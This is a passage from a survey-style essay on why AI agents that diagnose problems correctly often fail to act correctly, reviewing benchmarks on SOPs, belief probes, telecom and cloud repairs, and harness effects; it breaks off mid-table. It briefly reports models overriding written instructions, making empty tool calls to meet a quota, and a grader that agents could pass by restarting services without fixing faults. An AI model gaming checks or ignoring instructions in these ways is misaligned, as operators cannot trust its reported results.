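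Small models may be especially prone to such loops. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in models that search scientific papers to answer questions. A model may correctly work out that the answer is probably in another section, yet keep repeating the same search. The researchers trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to draft a plan and then follow it, which made them more efficient without reducing their accuracy. This is only indirect evidence of a smaller gap, because a model may also need fewer searches if it makes better plans.

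Reasoning before acting can nearly close such a gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models could judge that a task needed an external tool, and whether they then called one. It measured the gap as the share of tasks where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that all needed a tool, the gap was 42.58 percentage points for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 points for the reasoning version.

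### Asking for the facts and the action separately

Li and colleagues ran a much larger test, mostly on what they call System One models. These receive a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each, without writing text. They are fast and cheap, but there is no reasoning to inspect when they choose badly. The study covers 14 of them, including TypeSafe AI's JEV, and three ordinary language models that had to answer in the same way. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 serves as a comparison.

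The researchers asked the models for the next action and for facts such as the agent's location in 19,663 situations. Each question had its own prompt, which did not include the other questions or their answers. Nearly half of the situations come from simulated households, and most of the rest come from customer service, a cooking game and a simple grid world. In the simulators, scripted players produced the histories. Some players made random moves or gave invalid commands, so the models had to cope with detours and failed actions.

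The table gives the results for the six most accurate systems. All figures are percentages, and "facts right" means the model answered every factual question correctly.

| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong | Share of wrong actions with facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 85.2 |
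| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 80.9 |
| Eikos-27B | 69.1 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.6 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 78.0 |
| Clef-27B | 66.4 | 17.0 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 76.0 |
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 73.1 |

Between 73% and 85% of the wrong actions followed correct answers to every factual question. Li and colleagues conclude that the models "mostly read right and act wrong" and that this is the characteristic failure of strong models.

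The shares in the last column are less striking when compared with the models' overall accuracy on the factual questions. JEV had every fact right in 83.3% of situations. If its reading were unrelated to its actions, 83.3% of its wrong actions would also have followed a correct reading. The actual share is lower, at 73.1%, because JEV acted wrongly more often after misreading something (38% of the time) than after reading everything correctly (21%). The other five systems show the same pattern. The share also tends to rise with accuracy, because a model that seldom misreads has few misreadings that could explain its errors.

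A more useful figure is how often a model acts wrongly when it has every fact right, which ranges from about 10% for GPT-6.1 to 21% for JEV. This is a real weakness, but it is far smaller than the telecom gap. Many of these errors are also minor. In the household simulator, nearly nine in ten wrong actions by the more accurate fast systems added at most one step.

The errors overlap more than random slips would, though. Fourteen of the fast systems chose the right action more than half the time, but in the same 141 situations all fourteen got every fact right and still chose the wrong action. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of those situations.

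A wrong action after correct answers does not prove that the model ignored what it knew, because the questions may not have covered a fact that mattered. Suppose two repair tickets have the same active alarm and the same faulty board, but an engineer has already tried the clock repair on one of them without success. A model could correctly answer questions about the alarm and the board on both tickets and still have no basis for choosing between another repair and a phone call.

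According to Li and colleagues, the questions can support a diagnosis of "knew but did not act" only if at least one action is right in every situation where the questions have the same answers. They could not guarantee this for the natural situations in their benchmark, so they built a separate set of situations that meets the condition.

### A test in which the facts determine the action

Each of the 1,200 constructed situations has a goal, a history, nine possible actions, and a procedure made up of four numbered rules and a default action. The model must apply the first rule whose condition holds. The history establishes eight yes-or-no facts. Four of them determine which rule applies, and each of the other four suggests a plausible action outside the procedure. Later events can overturn earlier ones.

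The table gives the percentage of correct actions for two of the models under different conditions.

| Basis for the action | JEV | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, without the history | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| The history | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| The history and the four relevant facts | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| The history and the four irrelevant facts | 75.1 | 70.5 |
| The history and the model's own answers about the facts | 96.8 | 95.5 |
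| The model's own answers, combined by code | 99.6 | 98.7 |

JEV could read the relevant facts from the history almost perfectly, and apply the rules perfectly when given a list of the facts. But when it had to do both at once, it got about one action in five wrong. JEV had the same information in both cases, so its difficulty was in putting that information together, much as in the compositionality gap.

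JEV never applied a rule whose condition was false. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one whose condition also held. In 103, it acted on an irrelevant fact, and in the other 23 it took the default action even though a rule applied. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the history raised its score by 8 to 11 points, and removing the irrelevant facts raised it by 8. Neither change stopped it from applying rules out of order, but summarizing the facts in one place brought its score close to perfect.

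This suggests a way to build more reliable agents. The harness asks the model each factual question separately, and a short program applies the rules to the answers. The program never skips a rule, so any remaining errors come from the model's wrong answers. Someone has to write the rules as code first, which is realistic for an SOP with clear conditions. The graders in the customer service benchmark by Shi and colleagues already use such a program to find the correct action.

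Adding the model's answers to the prompt works almost as well and needs no code. To save money, the harness can limit this to situations where the model gives its first choice a probability below 70%. JEV then scored 93.2%, and the harness sent a second request in 38% of situations.

Not every model needs this help. Gemma-4-31B scored 99.1% from the history alone, also without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6.1, the only model in the test that reasoned before answering, scored 92.8%, but most of its errors were misreadings. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, and in 62 it applied a rule whose condition was false. Adding its own answers to the prompt hardly changed its score, because those answers repeated the misreadings. GPT-6.1 therefore chose a wrong action despite being able to state the relevant facts in only about 2% of the situations.

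### What is missing in more natural tasks

The same remedy helped much less in the benchmark's other situations. In a sample of 2,783, JEV chose the right action 80.6% of the time. Adding its own answers to the factual questions raised this by 2.1 points, and adding the correct answers raised it by 4.0. Most of the other models also gained only a few points.

The researchers then used 644 household situations to look for the missing information. In some trials, they gave the models lists of relevant facts, such as which objects the agent had seen and which places it had not searched. In other trials, they stated the next sub-goal. For example, if the task is to heat an egg and put it on a table, and the agent is holding the cold egg, the next sub-goal is to go to the microwave.

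JEV scored 71.6% without help. Supplying the facts added 5.3 points, supplying the sub-goal added 16.3, and supplying both added 21.3. When prompted for the sub-goal, JEV gave the right one only 66.8% of the time. The problem is partly a lack of knowledge, because a model that cannot identify the next step lacks information it needs to act, even if it has read everything correctly.

JEV made 183 errors in these situations. In 41% of them, it had every fact right but named the wrong sub-goal. In another 37%, it gave the right facts and the right sub-goal when asked separately, but still chose the wrong action. These errors are much closer to a real knowing-doing gap, and they occurred in about a tenth of the 644 situations. Nearly half of Clef's errors were of this kind.

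In the customer service situations, the researchers changed one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the changed records correctly. But in 83 comparisons between original and changed records, they switched to a different action only 22% to 57% of the time. This is a concern for operators that rely on a written SOP, because the SOP is useful only if a change in the facts changes what the agent does.

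More information can also make a model perform worse. In some household situations, the agent needed two objects and had seen only one of them. Giving Gemma a list of relevant facts, including the places it had not yet searched, led it to search when it should have fetched the object it had already found. Its accuracy in these situations fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

GPT-6.1, by contrast, chose the right action in 95.3% of the household situations but named the benchmark's sub-goal in only 35.2%. Either it can act correctly without being able to state the plan, or it uses different sub-goals that are just as good.

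Many of GPT-6.1's recorded errors elsewhere were not errors, because the benchmark's sets of correct actions leave out some good ones. The researchers searched ahead in the simulators and found that, among the actions marked wrong after a correct reading, 34% were optimal in the household simulator, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. Some of these actions may have been lucky guesses, since the search can use information that the agent has not seen.

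In customer service, GPT-6.1 had the lowest score of the six most accurate systems, at 70.9%. It often replied to the customer or checked a record again when the reference action was to make a change the customer had just confirmed. This caution accounts for 80% of its errors where the reference action was a tool call. A bank might prefer this caution to immediate action, so part of GPT-6.1's apparent gap between reading and acting comes from the answer key.

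### Looking for the facts inside the model

A model that can answer a factual question may not have used that information when it acted. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore also looked for the information inside the model. They recorded 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and every prompt showed the whole grid.

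The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probes estimated where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers treated the resulting probabilities as the model's belief about its situation. They also estimated the value the model assigned to each situation by finding the values that best explained its moves.

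The regret of a move is how much less valuable its result is than the result of the best move. Okcu and colleagues split the average regret into two parts:

Δ = R + I

The total, Δ, compares the model with a player who knows the exact situation. R, the belief-action gap, compares the model with a player who has the same uncertain belief but chooses the best move for it. I is the loss caused by the uncertainty itself. *STOCKTAKE* recommends comparisons like R, in which both players have the same information.

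For example, suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is at A and a 20% chance that it is at B. Moving up is worth 10 at A and 0 at B, while moving right is worth 4 at A and 5 at B. An agent that always knew its position would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. An agent with the probe's belief should move up, which is worth 8 on average. If it moves right instead, it averages 4.2. Its total regret is then 4.8, of which 3.8 is the belief-action gap (8 − 4.2) and 1 is due to uncertainty (9 − 8).

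The researchers compared the moves that gpt-oss-20b made after reasoning with moves that they made it choose immediately.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by 43%, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. In situations outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves the link between belief and action without giving the model a clearer picture of its situation.

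The drop in precision may be due to the probes reading only the last three tokens before the model answers. After a long stretch of reasoning, these tokens may carry less information about position, even though the model can still refer back to the grid. The estimated values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. R could therefore partly reflect errors in these estimates.

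Evidence from activations has a more general problem. Researchers train a probe with the correct answers, so it can learn to extract information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change it and see whether the action changes.

Okcu and colleagues shifted the activations towards a chosen move at a point where a probe could estimate quite well how firmly the model had settled on a move. The model then made the chosen move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random shift of the same size. Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. When they added a sentence that called the model's second choice correct, that move became the first choice every time if the model's eventual move had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. Other changes to the activations might have worked better,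 so the failed edits do not prove that the model makes no use of the information.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar separation in small models solving arithmetic problems. Their probes could detect almost perfectly whether an earlier step contained a planted mistake, but were little better than chance at predicting whether that mistake would lead to a wrong final answer.

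The model's own statements are more direct evidence. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning to ask which move it preferred. They also asked it six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. In 161 cases, its preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. In three other examples, the model moved towards a wall although it could correctly report that the way was blocked.

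The three wall examples clearly show a model acting against a fact it could state, but they are too few to show how common this is. The 66 cases are harder to interpret because knowing which neighbouring squares are walls does not reveal the shortest route to the goal. Six correct answers therefore do not determine the best move, and the cases fail the condition that Li and colleagues set for this kind of diagnosis.

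### Correct definitions and wrong applications

All these studies treat a correct statement as evidence that the model knows something. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference works for people but not necessarily for language models. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, so an examiner who asks for the definition doesn't need to test recognition too. A language model may define a concept correctly and still misunderstand it in a way that no person would. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

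In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to fill in a missing line so that the poem rhymed. It then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit one so that it did or did not fit the concept. The "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

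The first figure is double the models' actual classification error rate, which was about 27%. The researchers doubled it so that random guessing, which would get half of the classification questions wrong, would score 1. The writing and editing rates are ordinary error rates.

A second objection is that people may also fail these tasks. In some of them, the model had to judge whether a post from an online forum showed a particular psychological bias, and experts supplied the correct answers. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about a real post. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores.

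Relying on a single definition is also questionable, since teachers usually want to see a student use a concept before concluding that the student understands it. The researchers checked this by also requiring some correct classifications. With this added requirement, the models did only modestly better on further examples, which supports the researchers' argument.

In their second method, a model answers a question, writes related questions, answers those and then marks its own answers. The researchers count each marking error as a sign of misunderstanding and report a rate of 0.62, again doubled. They call this a lower bound because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. But a model that understands a concept can still make an occasional marking error, so the figure is a lower bound only if every such error counts as misunderstanding.

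The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. When asked to produce an example and later to classify it, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was also very consistent on this test, but overall it applied the concepts it had defined no better than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.

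If Mancoridis and colleagues are right, some apparent knowing-doing gaps are gaps in knowledge. A model might name a lost clock signal as the cause of an alarm because the two often appear together in text, without understanding what that cause implies for the repair. Its diagnosis score would then overstate how much it knew about the fault.

### Testing the view on telecom repairs

The telecom benchmark does not show whether its models had this problem, because no ticket tests for both the facts and the repair. The super cell alarm is slight evidence against it, since all four answers described earlier used a tool that matches the command in the prompt. These models acted on the main fact they had, and their answers differed from the reference mostly in conventions that the published prompt does not specify.

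All eight models also reasoned before answering, while the clearest evidence for this view comes from models that did not. This makes a 41-point gap between diagnosis and repair harder to explain as a failure to act on known facts. Reasoning does not rule out such failures, however, since Gemma 2 27B wrote out the correct scores and then pressed a different button.

Researchers could test the view by adding questions to each ticket about which tool clears the fault, which board it should act on, whether a check should come first and when to call an engineer. A program would then assemble the repair from the answers. If the assembled repairs scored far above the models' average of 13.9%, the models had the information but failed to combine it. If they scored about the same, the models probably lacked some of the information that the reference answers require.

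## The view that models lack the manual, the tools or the feedback

An engineer working on the Harbour Street ticket can consult the operator's rules and the vendor's manual, and can see whether the first step worked before choosing the second. A model that writes the whole repair in one reply can do none of this. On this view, its low score reflects the test conditions more than its ability, and should rise once researchers supply what was missing.

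### Rules that a model cannot work out

Suppose the operator requires every repair to end with a message to the duty engineer, even if the alarm has cleared. A new employee would learn this rule in the first week, but nothing about radio equipment implies it. A model that understood the base station perfectly would still leave the message out, so it would fail every ticket under exact-match scoring.

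Telecom benchmarks do contain steps of this kind. In *TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026), the expected response to a misaligned 5G antenna beam is to check a coverage map, identify the misalignment, adjust the beam and log the change in a ticket. The log entry is for record-keeping, and a model could fix the beam without it.

The super cell repair ends with a call to the tool `Notify Human For Handling`. Xiao and colleagues described this tool to the models as only for hardware work and cases where no other tool is suitable. The reference answer probably includes the call in case the alarm persists after the cleanup, but the description does not mention that use. A model that followed the description literally could reasonably leave the call out.

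The models may also have lacked knowledge of the equipment. They averaged only 57% on the benchmark's questions about wireless products, which cover topics such as hardware and parameter setting. But across the eight models, scores on these questions correlate only weakly with repair scores (0.22), and Qwen3-32B, which scored highest on them, wrote only 15% of the repairs correctly. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give little reason to expect more product knowledge alone to close the gap.

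### Telecom tasks with and without written instructions

*SKILLS* (Brett, 2026) tested whether written instructions help. Agents worked on 37 telecom tasks, such as creating an incident record or tracing a fault through a network, using tools connected to simulated versions of an operator's systems. Each agent did every task once with only the tools and once with a document added to its prompt. The document described the workflow, the business rules and the format of the result.

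To pass, an agent had to call the required tools, satisfy a model judge, and leave the right values in any records it changed. The table gives pass rates in percent. Nemotron appears twice because Brett also ran it with an instruction to call tools directly and skip repeated checks.

| Model | All tasks, tools only | All tasks, with document | Nine hardest, tools only | Nine hardest, with document |
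|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 67.6 | 81.1 | 44 | 78 |
| Nemotron 120B | 59.5 | 78.4 | 44 | 78 |
| Nemotron 120B, direct | 67.6 | 78.4 | 44 | 89 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 73.0 | 78.4 | 56 | 89 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 56.8 | 75.7 | 33 | 78 |

On the nine hardest tasks, the average pass rate rose from 44% to 82%, so the document removed about two-thirds of the failures. On the other 28 tasks, it rose only from 71% to 78%. The agents could use the tools and see the results in both conditions, so tools and feedback had not made up for the missing rules.

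Some of these rules are impossible to guess. One counts a disruption as 10 for a platinum customer, 7 for a gold customer and 4 for a silver customer. Another excludes locked equipment from the analysis because it is under planned maintenance.

The effect on the hardest tasks is large partly because Brett designed them so that a capable model should fail without the document, which is the only source of the necessary logic. The experiment is good evidence that models can use local rules once they have them, but it does not show how often missing rules cause failures in ordinary work. Brett also refined the documents using results from the same tasks, and each model attempted each task only once per condition. The hardest group has nine tasks, so a single task changes the score by 11 points.

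Between 16% and 38% of tasks still failed with the document, a range that includes two further models Brett tested. Some reasoning models overrode the document's instructions. For example, if it specified the code `g_5mn` for five-minute measurements, a model might write `PT5M`, the international standard for the same interval. Such a model had the rule in its prompt but did not follow it, so the failure fits the view that models do not act on what they know. Brett recommends that documents for reasoning models explicitly prohibit such substitutions.

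### Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt

In other studies, models had the rules from the start and still failed many times. These studies include the customer service benchmark by Shi and colleagues, and the medical coding and sentencing tasks, in which GPT-5 had to search manuals for the rules.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents complete standard operating procedures from 12 business areas, along with tools that return stored results. The best of 11 models, Claude 4 Opus, completed an average of 72.4% of tasks correctly. It got every patient registration right but only 27% of the tasks that required deciding what to do about flagged content. It nearly always reached the end of the procedure and gave an answer, so most of its failures were wrong results, not unfinished work. The newest models tested were from the Claude 4.5 family, from late 2025.

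Procedures with more steps were not always harder. Agents averaged 84% on an SOP for detecting abuse of a referral scheme, which has 28 steps and 12 decision points. They averaged 28% on one for annotating video, which has eight steps and two decision points but a longer text and many more tools. Nandi and colleagues caution that the two procedures differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference in scores.

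Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 20.8% of the video annotation tasks when it had 26 tools, of which only six were relevant, and 37% when it had only those six. It had the same SOP in both conditions, so the irrelevant tools caused the difference. The telecom benchmark, with 23 tools for repairs of perhaps three steps, may have created a similar difficulty. But even with only the relevant tools, the agent failed 63% of the video tasks.

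A complete SOP can still leave out knowledge that its readers need. Nandi and colleagues give the example of a patient registration document from a Texas university health centre. Steps 4 and 6 both require staff to verify the patient's insurance, without explaining how, or why they must do it twice. Staff at the clinic presumably know. The researchers deliberately included similar ambiguities in some of their SOPs, so a low score on those could mean either that the agent failed to follow the procedure or that the procedure lacked enough information.

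*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this ambiguity by giving every rule twice, in plain language for the agent and as code for the grader. Before booking a driving test, for example, the agent must confirm that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. The agent passes only if it breaks no rule, makes all the required checks and leaves the database in the correct state. If a program can decide every case from these rules, the agent should not need any unwritten knowledge.

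The seven models that attempted all 663 tasks passed between 31% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 69% (GPT-4o). On the healthcare tasks, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed 92%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 23% of the healthcare tasks and its reasoning version passed 83%, although the two versions used different formats for calling tools. These models are now old, but the comparison is still relevant because they all had the same rules. The weaker models therefore failed because of how they applied the rules.

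The procedure that works best for a model may also not be the one that people wrote. *SupChain-Bench* (2026) tests models on supply chain tasks based on SOPs. Models used tools most reliably in a set-up where they had no SOP and wrote their own procedure. They could apparently work out much of what the SOP contained, but a model could not work out a rule such as the requirement to message the duty engineer.

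### Seeing the result of each step

A repair plan written in advance has to cover results that are not yet available. Two checks that can each succeed or fail create four possible paths, and a complete plan needs a suitable ending for each. An agent that has the result of the first check can ignore two of those paths.

Feedback also lets an agent correct a wrong assumption. In one task from Roig (2025), *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, an agent must create two empty files in a named directory, but the instructions do not mention that the directory does not exist. An agent that tries to create a file gets an error message and can then create the directory and try again. The same mistake in a one-shot plan would make the whole plan fail.

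Roig read 900 runs by three models on this and similar tasks and found that the models often used feedback badly. Some guessed the structure of a database when a single command would have shown it. Others replaced a missing item with a similar one, or recovered from some errors but not others. Feedback therefore prevents failures caused by facts a model could not have known in advance, but only if the model looks for those facts and acts on what it finds. All 900 runs included feedback, so they do not show how much it raises success rates.

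Most models in EVM-QuestBench did better on the longer blockchain tasks, where they could see the result of each transaction. This suggests that feedback helps, but those tasks also differed in other ways. A fairer test would give a model the same telecom tickets twice, once asking for a written plan and once letting it run commands on a simulated base station that returns the result of each command.

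An operator could not rely on trial and error as much on a live network. A mistaken board reset could cut off customers before the agent noticed the mistake, and an alarm may take several minutes to clear after a correct repair.

### Planners, checkers and interpreters

An operator can also supply what a model lacks by giving part of the work to ordinary software, such as a symbolic planner. The planner takes a list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. If the operator makes the message to the duty engineer part of the goal, every plan will include it.

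In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues demonstrate such a system for travel bookings. A planner decides that the traveller needs a flight, a hotel and a taxi, and a language model chooses and books each one. A monitor checks the result of each booking. If the booking fails, the agent tries again. If it succeeds but no longer fits the plan, perhaps because the flight lands after the taxi is due, the system updates its description of the situation and makes a new plan.

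With a planner, the model doesn't have to choose and order the main steps, which is what the telecom repair task tests. But someone must first describe the actions accurately, and the planner can only be as reliable as its information about the current state. Daneshi and colleagues note that the agents supplying this information can make mistakes. Their system is a demonstration, so it is unclear how much a planner would raise success rates on telecom repairs.

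A checker does less, because it only blocks actions that break a rule. In a real service, the grading program used by Li, Huang and colleagues could block a driving test booking until the agent had confirmed the customer's age. But a checker does not help an agent that can't find the right action or that wrongly turns away an eligible customer. If someone has written all the rules as code, the program can choose the action itself, as it did when it combined JEV's answers about the facts.

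Code interpreters, which run programs that the model writes, remove mistakes in calculation. In another of Roig's tasks, the agent must find the average age of the customers in a file. It can calculate this exactly in Python, but it has to realise that it should. One of the recurring failures Roig lists is estimating an answer despite having a suitable tool.

Brett found the opposite problem with Nemotron. On tasks about network topology, it kept setting up temporary environments and writing Python scripts to call tools it could have called directly. Only five of its 159 tool calls did telecom work, and it often ran out of time.

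### Failures between the model and its harness

The harness can also carry out a different action from the correct one the model chose. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "intent-execution gap", which is different from the execution gap despite the similar name.

The examples given for this view come from programming. A model may try to change one copy of a line of code that appears in several places, but the harness changes every copy. The harness may also shorten a long test report and cut the line that records a failure, in which case the model will continue as if the test had passed.

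The Amazon researchers built a harness that prevents such misunderstandings. It rejects an edit that matches more than one place and requires a more precise one. After each successful edit, it lists the lines that changed. When it shortens a long output, it keeps the beginning and the end, because the final results are usually at the end. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* adds that showing the changes afterwards is not enough, because a wrong edit is already in the file and the model has to undo it.

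Some improvements help only some models. Claude models did better when the prompt asked for at least 50 tool calls, because they spent less time making assumptions and more time checking. Gemini and Grok models often responded by making empty calls until they reached 50.

With this harness, Gupta and colleagues matched or exceeded the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. They conclude that "harness friction" largely explains why other people often get lower scores than a model's developer reports. These results show that a simple harness can be as good as the developer's own, but not that a model could solve the tasks it fails with both.

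Other comparisons keep the model fixed and change the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports results for the model of that name on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. Nandi and colleagues ran Claude 4 Opus in two ways. One, called ReAct, has the model write down its reasoning before each tool call and allows it more rounds than the other.

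| Model and task | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, command-line tasks | 33.9 | 49.6 | 15.7 |
| Step 3.5 Flash, software bugs | 72.0 | 74.4 | 2.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus, average over all SOPs | 68.2 | 72.4 | 4.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus, aircraft inspection SOP | 45 | 97 | 52 |

The gap between the two aircraft inspection scores is larger than the average telecom gap, even though both runs used the same model, SOP and tools. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model could not carry out inspections. But ReAct did worse on some other SOPs, including one for detecting false traffic reports, where the score fell from 79% to 60%. Across all the procedures, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

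*From Question Answering to Task Completion* rejects the idea that the harness alone determines the results, and GPT-5 still failed half the command-line tasks with the better harness. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a case where DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed a bug under one harness but failed under two others. Both failed versions changed more of the program's behaviour than the request allowed. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence about the harness.

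None of this can directly explain the telecom repair scores, because no harness ran the commands. The nearest equivalent is a possible mismatch between Qwen3-235B's answer format and the format the grader accepts.

### Training on procedures

Developers can train a model on past repairs instead of supplying a manual with every request. Xiao and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. They also cite earlier work on reasoning models for finding the causes of 5G faults. Such training might improve a model's diagnoses, but the execution gap would grow unless its repairs improved too.

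Xiao and colleagues credit the high workflow scores to training in tool use as well as to the mixture-of-experts design. Their evidence is a correlation between the design and the scores, but it relies partly on misclassifying Qwen3-235B as a model without this design. The model's full name, Qwen3-235B-A22B, indicates a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time.

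Roig provides a better comparison, between DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, which have the same architecture. V3.1 received more reinforcement learning after its initial training and scored higher on tasks with tools. Roig attributes its reliability mainly to this extra training. The result suggests that a model can become better at acting without becoming larger, although the training covered general skills, not the procedures of a particular industry.

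Training on one operator's repairs could raise a model's score by making it better at planning repairs, or by teaching it that operator's conventions, such as checking the alarm only after the cleanup and always messaging the duty engineer. Researchers could tell which had happened by testing the trained model on a second operator's tickets. If the improvement disappeared, the model had mostly learned the first operator's conventions, which a page of written rules might have supplied with far less effort.

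## Whether acting is always harder than diagnosing

Xiao and colleagues describe models as competent diagnosticians but failing field engineers, which implies that diagnosis is the easier half of the job. Their benchmark makes diagnosis easier than it would be in practice, because the model receives alarms and readings that somebody has already collected. An engineer on a real network starts with a complaint and has to decide which devices to examine. Other benchmarks include this search, and some judge a repair by whether the service comes back. Agents score higher at acting than at diagnosing in several of these other benchmarks.

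### Telecom faults without collected evidence

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 234 tasks that 15 senior telecom engineers wrote from real maintenance cases. Most of the researchers work at Huawei, a telecom equipment maker.

In 126 of the tasks, the agent must diagnose a fault. It might be told only that a computer at one site cannot reach a certain address. It then sends commands to network devices from several manufacturers, and the harness returns replies recorded from real devices. The answer must list every root cause and, for each, give the device, the port or other object affected, and the type of fault.

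In the other 108 tasks, the agent must find the path that traffic takes between two points, listing each device and outgoing port in order. If there are several paths, it must find them all. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly. Codex is a programming harness from OpenAI, Claude Code is one from Anthropic, and HermesAgent is another harness.

| Agent | Root causes | Paths |
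|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6 | 88.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9 | 32.4 |
| HermesAgent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4 | 40.7 |
| HermesAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5 | 26.9 |
| Human experts | 81.0 | 96.3 |

Three of the four agents did better on paths, and so did the human experts. Claude Code did about equally well on both, with a difference of 2.5 points that is well within the margin of error for this number of tasks.

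Reconstructing a path is procedural work, because the agent follows the traffic from device to device and uses what it learns at each one to choose the next. For the tasks Codex solved, the experts' reference solutions average about 42 checks per path and six per diagnosis. If small errors simply accumulated over steps, Codex should have done worse on paths than on diagnoses.

However, a path differs from a repair because the agent changes nothing on the network, and no task in the benchmark allows it to. These results are therefore evidence against the general claim that procedures are harder than diagnoses, but they don't show whether repairs are harder.

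Exact-match scoring also lowers the diagnostic scores. In 28 tasks, the causes include switched-off ports, 60 in total, and the agent must list every one. Codex scored 79% for naming the type of fault in these tasks but got the complete answer right in only two. The published rates imply that it was right in 58 of the other 98 tasks, or 59%. Strict scoring can thus make diagnosis look hard for the same reason that it makes repair look hard in the telecom benchmark by Xiao and colleagues.

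An agent can reach a correct diagnosis without investigating properly. In 47 of the 60 tasks that Codex diagnosed correctly, it skipped at least one check in the experts' solution. Yan and colleagues regard this as a failure to gather the evidence that operators need. But their grader recognises only one set of commands per task, so Codex may have established the same facts in another way.

### Diagnosing and repairing the same cloud failure

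Researchers have studied repair more directly in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large online services running. AIOpsLab, the Microsoft Research framework that *RIVA* (2026) uses for its experiments, divides this work into detecting a failure, locating it, diagnosing its cause and mitigating it. Mitigation means ending the failure's effects, whether or not the agent removes the cause.

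Comparisons between diagnosing and acting depend heavily on the graders, some of which make acting look easier than diagnosing. AIOpsLab passes a mitigation if every service is running afterwards, while another benchmark, ITBench, passes it if the alert clears (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026, *Incident-Arena*). According to *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the system, which clears the alert without fixing the defect. In AIOpsLab, by contrast, a correct diagnosis can fail because it does not match the stored label.

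Clark and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a benchmark of 90 failures in live systems. For each failure, the agent has to investigate, submit a written diagnosis, and then keep working until it considers the failure repaired, all in the same run.

A judge model compares the diagnosis with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. The judge's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

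The researchers ran every agent with and without noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the failure. The table gives the percentage of runs with each result. The last two columns come from subtracting the share of runs in which the agent both diagnosed and acted correctly. Stratus is an agent designed for site reliability engineering (SRE).

| Agent | Noise | Diagnosed | Repaired | Diagnosed but not repaired | Repaired but not diagnosed |
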